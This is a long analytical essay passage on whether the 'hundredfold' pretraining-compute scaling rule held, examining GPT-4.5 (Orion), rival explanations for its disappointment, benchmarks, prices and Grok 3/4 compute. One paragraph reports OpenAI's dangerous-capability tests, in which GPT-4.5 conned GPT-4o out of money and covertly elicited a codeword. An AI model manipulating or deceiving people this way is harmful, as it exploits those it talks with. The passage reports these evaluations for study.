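A balanced tenfold run has about 3.2 times as many parameters as GPT-4 and reads about 3.2 times as many tokens. After 20% of the run, the model has read only 0.63 times as much text as GPT-4 did. Take GPT-4 as balanced too, and set both exponents at 0.353, the value from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The penalty for finite parameters is then 67% of GPT-4's and the penalty for finite data is 118%. Averaged, they leave the model with 92% of GPT-4's reducible loss:

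$$\frac{3.16^{-0.353} + 0.632^{-0.353}}{2} \approx 0.92$$

By this calculation the model draws level with GPT-4 after about 14% of its training and finishes with 67% of GPT-4's reducible loss.

However, the formula describes finished runs. Developers usually make large corrections to the parameters for most of a run and much smaller ones towards the end, following a plan called the learning-rate schedule. The smaller corrections let the parameters settle, which lowers the loss further. A model 20% of the way through a long schedule therefore predicts text less well than a model that has completed a short schedule on the same number of tokens. Parity should then come later than 14%, so a report of 20% or 25% is compatible with a run that was going to plan.

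Better training methods, however, make the 20% figure less impressive. If algorithms had improved tenfold in two years, as Aschenbrenner's trend implies, a run in 2024 should have matched GPT-4 with about a tenth of its physical compute, and reaching that level 20% of the way through the run would be late. How to read the figure also depends on which tests were used to judge "GPT-4 level", and on whether the model was compared with GPT-4 before or after post-training. With so much unknown, the figure is weak evidence for either side.

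Dataconomy's conclusion about the remaining 80% of the training run does not follow. That part multiplies the compute by five, about a third of a generation under the rule, and includes the end of the training schedule, when the loss drops further.

### Rival explanations

Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in May 2024 to found a company called Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known diagnosis. Hu and Tong reported him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". That word appears in their paraphrase. In the sentences they quoted directly, he said that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling", that researchers were now back in an age of discovery, and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". He spoke with unusual authority, but he had been gone from OpenAI for most of Orion's main run, and his new company was selling investors an alternative to larger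 pretraining runs. (He returned to the theme at greater length in 2025.)

A plateau could mean that Orion's loss fell as the scaling law predicts but users saw little change, because the law has diminishing returns. It could also mean that the loss fell by less than predicted, in which case the law had stopped holding at this scale. Comparing Orion's loss with the prediction would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but no outlet had a loss figure to compare.

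Many of the sources blamed a shortage of good text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, which excerpts the Journal's report, quotes Sutskever telling a conference in December that data is "the fossil fuel of AI" because there is "but one internet". If GPT-4 used the reported 13 trillion tokens, a run with ten times the compute would need about 41 trillion, assuming model size and data grew in equal proportion. OpenAI paid programmers and mathematicians to write new material, but the Journal calculated that a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At that pace, they would need more than 5,000 years to match GPT-4's training text, so commissioned text could fill only particular gaps.

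The number of tokens alone probably can't explain a large disappointment at this scale. If OpenAI had put all the extra compute into parameters and trained on no more text than before, the formula with equal exponents would still predict a 28% cut in reducible loss, compared with 33% for a balanced run. The employees complained mostly about the kind of text, which the formula has no term for. Two of Bloomberg's sources attributed Orion's poor coding partly to a lack of code in its training data, and the Journal's sources described too little variety.

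OpenAI also trained Orion partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 and o1. According to The Decoder, an employee feared that the new model would resemble the older ones in some respects. The DeepLearning.AI summary presents this resemblance as something OpenAI had found. The claim became firmer in the retelling, which is a reason to rely on the earlier wording.

Large runs can also disappoint because of faults in the runs themselves. Hu and Tong mention hardware failures, power shortages and the fact that researchers may not learn how good a model is until a run of several months ends. Another example is the data problem in OpenAI's run of May 2024. The scaling law assumes data of constant quality and a run that works, so a botched run does not refute it. But laboratories rely on small runs to predict large ones, and OpenAI's data problem showed up only in the large run. If bigger runs regularly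 bring problems that small runs can't reveal, a developer will get less from ten times the compute than the law predicts, even if the law is correct.

Finally, a model can improve as predicted and still not be worth selling, because a larger model usually costs more per answer. The Journal's sources weighed Orion's improvement against its running cost, and Bloomberg's source did the same for Claude 3.5 Opus. The hundredfold rule is about ability, not ability per dollar, so it could still hold if a model disappointed commercially for this reason.

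### What the companies and their defenders replied

Altman answered on X, "There is no wall." OpenAI had declined to comment to Reuters and Bloomberg, and Platformer took the post as a denial of what the reports implied, though not necessarily of their individual claims. Two weeks earlier, he had told Reddit users that OpenAI was prioritizing o1 and its successors and lacked the computing power to launch many things in parallel. This suggests that competing priorities and limited computing power may also have delayed Orion. The Journal's sources likewise described product teams and Orion researchers fighting over chips.

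Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. That same week, an experimental Gemini model debuted in first place on a closely watched leaderboard, ahead of GPT-4o.

Anthropic referred Bloomberg to a podcast interview with Dario Amodei published two days before the article. In it he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. He said Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus but declined to give a date. His prediction about scaling concerned the field as a whole and did not address how well Opus had performed. Platformer wrote that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, but that many people there would, in its view, be relieved by a slowdown and would admit to one.

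*No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, argued that pretraining is only one part of development, so a plateau in pretraining need not stop AI progress. This is a good reply to the headlines about the end of AI progress, but it does not support the hundredfold rule, which is about pretraining.

The most direct challenge to the leaks came on 11 December from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. *Scaling Laws* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training, performed well and scaled as it should. According to the article, Anthropic kept the model for internal use, to generate synthetic training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help score Sonnet's outputs during reinforcement learning. The improved Sonnet, released in October 2024, gave customers much of the benefit at about the old running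 cost, so, it said, Anthropic had little commercial reason to sell Opus.

Patel and colleagues dismissed the press reports as "noisy leaks", but they named no source for their own claim about Opus and gave no scores. They also pointed to spending, such as the 400,000 chips that Amazon was preparing for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion. Such orders show that the companies expected to use more compute, but not that they expected to use it for pretraining, since the same chips can run reinforcement learning or serve customers.

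Their account and Bloomberg's conflict less than they appear to, because a model can follow its scaling curve and still improve too little to justify its price.

### What later evidence confirmed

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. That confirms the delay but not the reason, because a company would withhold a model that had trained badly and also one that had trained well but cost too much to serve.

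In January 2025, Amodei disputed part of the SemiAnalysis story, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the rumour about Opus. But Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024. Those dates fit the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, better than the October version that SemiAnalysis had described, so his denial may not cover the October version. In the same essay, he wrote that companies sometimes train larger models that "needed more than one try to get right", but he did not name the companies or models.

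Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024. The model reportedly missed internal targets, but Google has not published them, so the claim remains unverified.

The reports on Orion proved the most accurate. Bloomberg's source had said that OpenAI was unlikely to release the model before early 2025, and it came out as GPT-4.5 on 27 February. It was also expensive to run, as reported. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, gave prices 15 to 30 times those of GPT-4o. OpenAI staff later confirmed that they had dealt with faults during the run, though they focused more on software and hardware than on the lack of variety in the data. Outsiders could now test the employees' central claim that the gain in ability was small for the compute used.

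## The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview", nearly two years after GPT-4. It gives the fairest test of the hundredfold rule among the larger models of this period. The same company made both models, and GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering, so the methods behind o1 can't explain its gains. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of compute. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) credits changes in architecture and optimisation as well as compute and data, and describes new post-training methods that used data from smaller models.

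### How much compute the model used

OpenAI declined to give the model's size or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*. The usual figure of ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute comes from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company and had a few days' early access to the model. Willison (2025) quotes him in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* as saying that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". OpenAI's Mark Chen similarly told the newsletter Big Technology that the model was at the "next order of magnitude" on the company's projections.

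Outsiders reach a similar figure from hardware. Suppose OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together can perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. Suppose also that the run lasted three months, or 7.8 million seconds, and that the chips did useful work at 40% of their peak speed. The total is then

$$10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Two months of training would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and four months about 4 × 10²⁶. That is roughly 10 to 19 times the central estimate for GPT-4, or between half and two-thirds of a generation under the rule. OpenAI has not confirmed any of the inputs to these estimates.

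Cost estimates imply a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI used a figure of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining to illustrate an argument, and in a note it put the model's training cost slightly below the $500 million or so for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, $200 million pays for 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million pays for 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

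Outsiders can only guess how OpenAI divided the compute between parameters and text. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a review of the model, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that it had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, five times as many as GPT-4, and was trained on twice as much text. He put the active parameters, those used to process any one token, at about 600 billion, compared with about 200 billion for GPT-4. These estimates are not quite consistent, because training compute depends on the active parameters, and using three times as many with twice the text takes only six times the compute.

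Kahn reported other outside estimates of 4 or 5 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5 and perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. On those figures, a run with ten times the compute would have used about four times as much text, if the share of parameters active for each token stayed the same. Under the Chinchilla formula with equal exponents, parameters and text would each increase 3.2 times. Outsiders can't tell how close GPT-4.5 came to that balance.

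OpenAI added some confusion. In the first version of the system card, the document on safety tests that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" but was its largest, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Hours later the company removed the words "not a frontier model", and Kahn could find no clear reason. The remark makes sense in context, because OpenAI wrote in the next sentence that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research (OpenAI's agent for research tasks) on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

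The part about efficiency is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4.5's methods could match GPT-4 with less than a tenth of the compute. Combined with ten times the physical compute, that would increase effective compute a hundredfold. But the sentence may instead mean that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's effective compute in total, in which case physical compute grew by less than ten times. "Ten times" seems more likely to mean physical compute, because Karpathy referred specifically to pretraining compute and the hardware calculation gives at least a tenfold physical increase. The size of the gain from algorithms remains unknown.

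### Scores on OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released four weeks earlier.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
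| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (multilingual exam questions) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |
| SimpleQA, correct answers (factual recall) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated answers (lower is better) | 61.8% | 37.1% | 80.3% |

The table in the announcement leaves out the GPT-4 of March 2023, which is the model needed to test the rule. Its baseline is GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after GPT-4 and benefited from better methods, so the gains shown probably understate the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4. But the full distance would include two years of improvements unrelated to the larger run. Defenders of GPT-4.5 have said that it scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. That figure is difficult to use because scores on such tests depend heavily on the tools and software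 around the model, and those improved a great deal over the two years.

GPT-4.5's clearest gain over GPT-4o is in factual recall. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with definite answers, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Its hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, was 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. Correct and wrong answers add up to 99.6% for GPT-4.5 and 100% for GPT-4o, so both models attempted almost every question. GPT-4.5 therefore gave fewer wrong answers because it had learned more facts, and hardly because it declined more questions. By the same calculation, o1 declined about 9% of the questions.

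The system card reports a similar gain on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, o1 55% and GPT-4o 28%. One would expect this kind of improvement from a larger network and more text, since a model has to store facts in its parameters and can't work out an obscure date by reasoning for longer.

Mathematics shows the opposite pattern. The AIME, an invitational competition for American high-school students, has 30 problems a year across two exams. GPT-4.5's score corresponds to 11 of them, GPT-4o's to fewer than 3 and o3-mini's to 26. GPT-4.5 solved about four times as many as GPT-4o, which is a large gain for a model that doesn't write out long reasoning. But o3-mini, which does, gained far more, and tmychow puts its price at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. It also scored higher than GPT-4.5 on science questions and on SWE-bench Verified.

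GPT-4.5 fell short of the specialists' score of about 80% on GPQA. Aschenbrenner had expected models to pass that score within a generation or two. The small reasoning model came within a point of the specialists' score without a larger pretraining run.

Reasoning training doesn't explain every result that went against GPT-4.5. On the coding test run by the developers of the programming tool Aider, Willison lists these scores:

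| Model | Aider polyglot score | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% | Yes |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 45% | No |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | No |

GPT-4.5 almost doubled GPT-4o's score here, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched off, beat GPT-4.5 by 15 points. Anthropic told Lambert that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 with much less compute. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's work on data and post-training evidently helped coding more than OpenAI's extra pretraining did, which fits the earlier leak about a lack of code in Orion's training text.

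GPT-4.5 also showed a less expected strength, persuasion, in OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. In one simulated game, it played a con artist and persuaded GPT-4o to hand over money in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model tested. It succeeded partly by asking for only two or three dollars at a time, so deep research extracted more money overall. In another game, GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without raising suspicion 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research.

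GPT-4.5 showed a moderate gain on longer tasks. METR tested an early version on tasks that require a model to act on its own, and the results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. METR had only a week for testing and used supporting software designed for o1, so a better setup might have raised the result.

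### Price and withdrawal

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison had it summarise a 324-comment discussion, which took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. At GPT-4o's prices the same job would have cost about eight cents.

GPT-4.5 cost only 2.5 times as much as the standard version of the original GPT-4. Interconnects recalls that this version was still listed at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and that the version accepting longer inputs cost twice as much. The 2.5-fold difference is roughly what one would expect if a balanced tenfold increase in compute makes a model about three times larger. Between the two releases, however, OpenAI had cut its prices twelvefold for input and sixfold for output, first with GPT-4 Turbo and then with GPT-4o, and customers in 2025 compared GPT-4.5 with the lower prices they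 were already paying. Lambert expected the price of GPT-4.5 to fall similarly as chips with more memory arrived.

OpenAI also had too few chips to serve everyone at once, so it first offered the model only to developers and to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It wrote in the announcement that it was considering whether to keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. Six weeks after the release, it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API, as tmychow recounts. Gwern Branwen's *‘GPT-4.5’ directory* also lists the model's removal from the menu of models on ChatGPT's website.

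GPT-4.5's brief availability in the API is weak evidence about its ability, since OpenAI could use the same chips for cheaper models or new training runs. Box, a company that stores and manages business documents, tested the model before release and found it about 20% better at extracting the right information from very large datasets. Its chief executive, Aaron Levie, told Axios that banks and law firms would pay five or ten times more for such a gain on critical work. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.5, however, were 15 to 30 times those for GPT-4o.

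### What users and reviewers thought

OpenAI asked testers to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and the cheaper GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on only 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query, although OpenAI presented warmth and natural conversation as two of the new model's main strengths.

Karpathy ran an informal public poll on X with five pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won four of them. GPT-4.5 could still be better overall. If it gives the better answer to 57% of queries, it will lose at least four out of five comparisons about 11% of the time. Five prompts chosen by one person can't show which model people generally prefer, however many people vote on each.

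Lambert suggested another reason for the close results. Developers often distill their largest model, which means training smaller models on its outputs. He thought it likely that OpenAI had distilled Orion into the latest GPT-4o, and that the smaller model's speed had then allowed more rounds of post-training. If he is right, the GPT-4o in the poll already had some of GPT-4.5's abilities, and every comparison with GPT-4o understates what the large run achieved. Lambert had no inside information, and OpenAI has not confirmed his account.

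Karpathy's own impression was more favourable than the results of his poll. He remembered a hackathon two years earlier where participants looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but convincing examples were hard to find. Testing GPT-4.5 felt similar to him, with everything "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to. Fidelity's *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* quotes another part of his post, in which he called the release a measurement of the "slope of capability" that comes from pretraining a bigger model.

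Karpathy compared one half-step with the previous one, as the rule requires. By his account, they brought similar gains and the rule held. But he was relying on memory, and others remembered the earlier step as larger. Lambert wrote that the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had taken the experience of using these models "from okay to good", and the move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 "from great to really great". He had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious, and admitted that they were not.

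GPT-4.5's improvements were hard to notice partly because users had fewer failures left to see. If a model already answers most everyday questions well, its successor will improve mainly on questions that few people ask, and casual testing won't reveal the difference. That would make GPT-4.5 seem less impressive than it was. It also weakens the rule in the form most people cared about, that a hundred times more compute would bring a jump ordinary users would recognise.

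Press reviews were mostly negative. Kahn wrote that Orion was already less capable than its competitors and that Anthropic had taken the lead in AI for the time being. He quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". Xataka On, a technology site, judged it no better than its rivals in almost every respect and concluded that traditional models were making little progress. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* called the model expensive, slow and outdated, but described it as preparation for a bigger jump. *With GPT-4.5, OpenAI Trips Over Its Own AGI Ambitions* praised its casual tone and described it as less cloying to talk to.

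Most of these verdicts compare GPT-4.5 with the best products on sale in February 2025. That comparison was fair for a customer to make, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued more carefully that, because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025. The rule doesn't cover which use of compute is best. Whether GPT-4.5's scores fit the trend set by smaller models is a separate, statistical question.

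### How OpenAI's team described the training run

In April 2025 OpenAI published *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion between Altman and three members of the team. Glenn Lockwood's published notes quote many passages at length, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* gives a machine-generated summary with further quotations. The discussion is the most detailed public account of a training run at this scale, though it comes entirely from people who worked on the model.

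One of the speakers confirmed the naming convention, saying that OpenAI treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described GPT-4.5 as an attempt at another tenfold jump. According to Deciphr AI's summary, the team wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Since "smarter" has no unit, "ten times" probably refers to some measure of compute.

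The project took about two years and, at its height, used almost all of OpenAI's effort. The team spent roughly a year preparing for the main run, partly by doing several very large trial runs. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI divided the training among several. All the chips in a run have to exchange corrections to the parameters to keep their copies of the model consistent, which is harder between clusters because the connections are longer and slower. Tootoonchian said the software used for GPT-4 could not have handled this without changes.

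Hardware failures were frequent early in the run and became rarer as the engineers learned how the new machines behaved. The team also started the run with unsolved problems and fixed them along the way. Its status tracker at first showed an estimated training time of about two years, which fell as the fixes took effect.

The best-known fault was in PyTorch, the open-source software library OpenAI uses to train its models. The run crashed perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, and engineers saw several symptoms that seemed to have separate causes. They voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes. PyTorch's function for adding up numbers contained a bug, as ZenML, a software company, also describes. The bug appeared only in a rare case that most users never encounter but OpenAI's code triggered. All the symptoms disappeared once an engineer found and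 corrected the faulty line.

These details support the earlier reports of a difficult run, but they don't show that the faults made the finished model worse. Chen had told Big Technology that OpenAI often stops a run, examines it and starts again, and had done so with GPT-4 and the reasoning models. The team said some changes made during training had helped more than expected. Outsiders can't tell how good the model would have been without the faults, so ten times the compute may be able to produce a slightly better model than GPT-4.5.

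The speakers also said that OpenAI had been limited mainly by compute up to GPT-4, but became "much more data bound" with GPT-4.5, at least for some kinds of data. They thought the model design behind GPT makes good use of text but can draw only so much insight from a given amount. They expected research to turn to data efficiency, with improvements of "10% here, 20% there" adding up over time.

A developer would have to combine about six of these improvements at 20% each, or twelve at 10% each, to get the effect of 3.2 times as much data from the existing text. The second half of the generation would require the same number again if no new text became available.

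The team's most important claim was that test loss had behaved as expected. One speaker said the defining features of the GPT models are that developers can predict the test loss in advance and that "lower test loss means greater intelligence" in ways nobody fully understands. He attributed the model's better common sense and grasp of nuance to cutting the loss by a few extra bits. He was speaking loosely, since the constants estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues imply that a tenfold increase from GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by only about 0.04 bits per token.

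If the claim is true, Sutskever's "plateau" was in what users noticed, not in the loss. But OpenAI has not published the loss curve or its prediction, so outsiders cannot check the team's claim, and the team had reasons to defend both the project and the case for larger runs.

The team measured loss on OpenAI's own internal code, which had never been on the internet. Most public text may already be in the training data, and a model that has memorised the test will look better than it is. The team considered this code their best test set for measuring how well the model predicted text, yet coding was one of the areas where GPT-4.5 trailed cheaper models. A model can get better at predicting the next token of a program without improving as much at finding and fixing bugs.

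The speakers remembered the release quite differently from how the press had described it. One said people had liked GPT-4.5 much more than OpenAI had expected. Days after the discussion appeared, the company announced that developers would lose access to the model.

### Whether the model was meant to be GPT-5

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. In their account, Orion never showed the broad jump in ability expected of GPT-5, and OpenAI seems to have chosen a lower number to set lower expectations. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, but gives no evidence of its own. The opposing view is that OpenAI followed the naming convention for a run with ten times the compute, whatever the results.

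Altman's public statements don't settle the matter. In his roadmap of 12 February 2025, which Thompson reproduces, he wrote that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, and that GPT-5 would be a system combining several technologies, including the reasoning model o3. Almost a year earlier, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about GPT-5's release date, Altman had spoken of "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI may therefore not have decided on a name before the main run began.

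A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 in compute alone would have needed about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 20 months at 40% of peak speed. OpenAI is very unlikely to have planned a hundredfold increase for 2024 unless it expected several times more chips or meant to count better algorithms towards the total. Some observers believe that it hoped for more compute than it got and stopped at ten times GPT-4's compute after repeated faults. The team said that it had been aiming for a tenfold jump, but it said so only after the release.

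How much we can learn about the rule from GPT-4.5 depends on how large an increase in compute OpenAI planned. If it planned a hundredfold increase and managed only a tenfold one, the rule's prediction for a full generation remains untested. If it planned a tenfold increase and still hoped to call the result GPT-5, its leaders expected a full generation's improvement from half a generation's physical compute. They would have been counting on better algorithms and post-training to supply the rest, as Aschenbrenner did, and the disappointment inside the company would bear on that broader expectation.

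## Grok 3, Grok 4, Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was one model from one company, so a second run of about the same size would make the evidence a good deal stronger. Commentators also drew conclusions about scaling from four other models of 2025: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, Llama 4 Behemoth from Meta, and GPT-5 from OpenAI. Only Grok 3 comes close to being a second test of the hundredfold rule, which would require a model with much more pretraining compute than its predecessors and some way for outsiders to separate the effect of that compute from the effect of post-training.

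The estimates for Grok 3 and Behemoth below come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 comes from its summary of its research findings. The last column treats all of a model's compute as pretraining, which overstates the increase for Grok 4.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Generations beyond GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
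| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | – | – |

### Grok 3

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company had launched Colossus the previous September with 100,000 H100 chips, and its researchers said that Grok 3 took 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models", without naming them. Epoch AI's estimate is 15 times its figure for Grok 2. Grok 3 was also the first model that Epoch put above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

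The estimate may be a little high. At 40% of peak speed, the rate assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, 100,000 H100s would need about four and a half months to perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released Grok 3 only about five and a half months after launching Colossus, and needed some of that time for post-training. If Grok 3 used ten times Grok 2's compute instead of 15, the total falls to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 times GPT-4's. Either way, the step from GPT-4 is somewhat more than half a generation, close to the step OpenAI took with GPT-4.5.

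xAI published these scores for Grok 3 and a smaller version, Grok 3 mini, with extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.2% | 39.7% | 9.3% | – | 39.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.4% | 66.2% | 53.6% | 64.7% | 59.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.0% | 41.5% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
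| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 79.9% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 43.6% | 21.7% | 38.2% | 44.3% | 24.9% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 73.2% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 72.7% | – |

Grok 3 improved on GPT-4o most in mathematics and programming, and little in factual recall. GPT-4.5 scored 15 points lower than Grok 3 on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and 19 points higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Since the two models took similar amounts of compute, the difference must come largely from how their developers used it.

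xAI charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 3, a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. The low prices suggest that Grok 3 is a smaller network trained on more text, which would fit its weaker recall of facts. They also suggest that xAI accepted a higher loss than a balanced run would have reached so that the model would be cheap to serve.

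Grok 3 mini's results suggest that the size of the run does not explain the whole gain. Without extended reasoning, the small model solved four times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o and almost matched the full Grok 3 on MMLU-Pro. xAI has not published how much compute it used to train the mini, but a smaller model would normally take much less. Much of the improvement in mathematics therefore probably came from xAI's data and training methods. The full model's clearest advantage over the mini was on SimpleQA, where it scored twice as high.

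Most of the attention went to Grok 3 (Think), a version that xAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. xAI reported that it scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, held a week earlier. The model answered each problem 64 times, and xAI took the most common answer. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* covered the dispute about whether xAI could fairly claim to have beaten OpenAI. The dispute had little to do with pretraining, because both the reasoning training and the repeated attempts add to what the base model can do.

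Otherwise Grok 3 was received more warmly than GPT-4.5. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary, concluded that putting more computation into training "remains a viable path" to more capable AI. Expectations partly explain the difference in reception. xAI had released its first model only in November 2023, so catching up with the leaders counted as a success, while OpenAI was expected to improve on its own products.

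Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an independent measure that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* gives the model 137, compared with 136 for GPT-4.5 and 130 for the version of Grok 2 that xAI released in December 2024. Two companies with different methods and similar compute had reached nearly the same level, as one would expect if compute mattered a great deal.

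But an open model that Alibaba released in April 2025 also scored 137, and Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from Alibaba. If the list is right, Alibaba matched Grok 3 with less than 1/46 of the compute. Alibaba's model could reason at length before answering, so this comparison again shows how much post-training can make up for a smaller training run.

Grok 3 is therefore a second half-step, though the effect of compute is harder to isolate than with GPT-4.5. xAI was a young company whose methods were improving quickly, so the seven points between Grok 2 and Grok 3 reflect more than extra compute. The result is compatible with steady gains from pretraining, but it can't show how large a full generation's gain would be.

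### Grok 4

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. At the launch, Elon Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which R&D World quotes him as calling "100 times more training than Grok 2". This total is easy to mistake for pretraining compute. If he had meant pretraining, Grok 4 would have been the first model since GPT-4 to have a full generation's increase, and an ideal test of the rule.

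He was combining two different quantities. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, in The Information, reported that the second factor of ten applied to reinforcement learning alone. xAI presented Grok 3 and Grok 4 as using equal pretraining compute. Total compute is the sum of pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in the smaller part doesn't multiply the total by ten. If Grok 3 took 100 units of pretraining and 2 of reinforcement learning, ten times the reinforcement learning would bring Grok 4's total to 120 units, 18% more than Grok 3's. Epoch's estimates of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 show a similarly small increase, and they put Grok 4 at about 17 times Grok 2's compute.

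xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on 200,000 chips. The company wrote that new software and algorithms had made this training six times more efficient, and that it had extended the training problems from mathematics and programming to many other subjects where a computer can check the answer.

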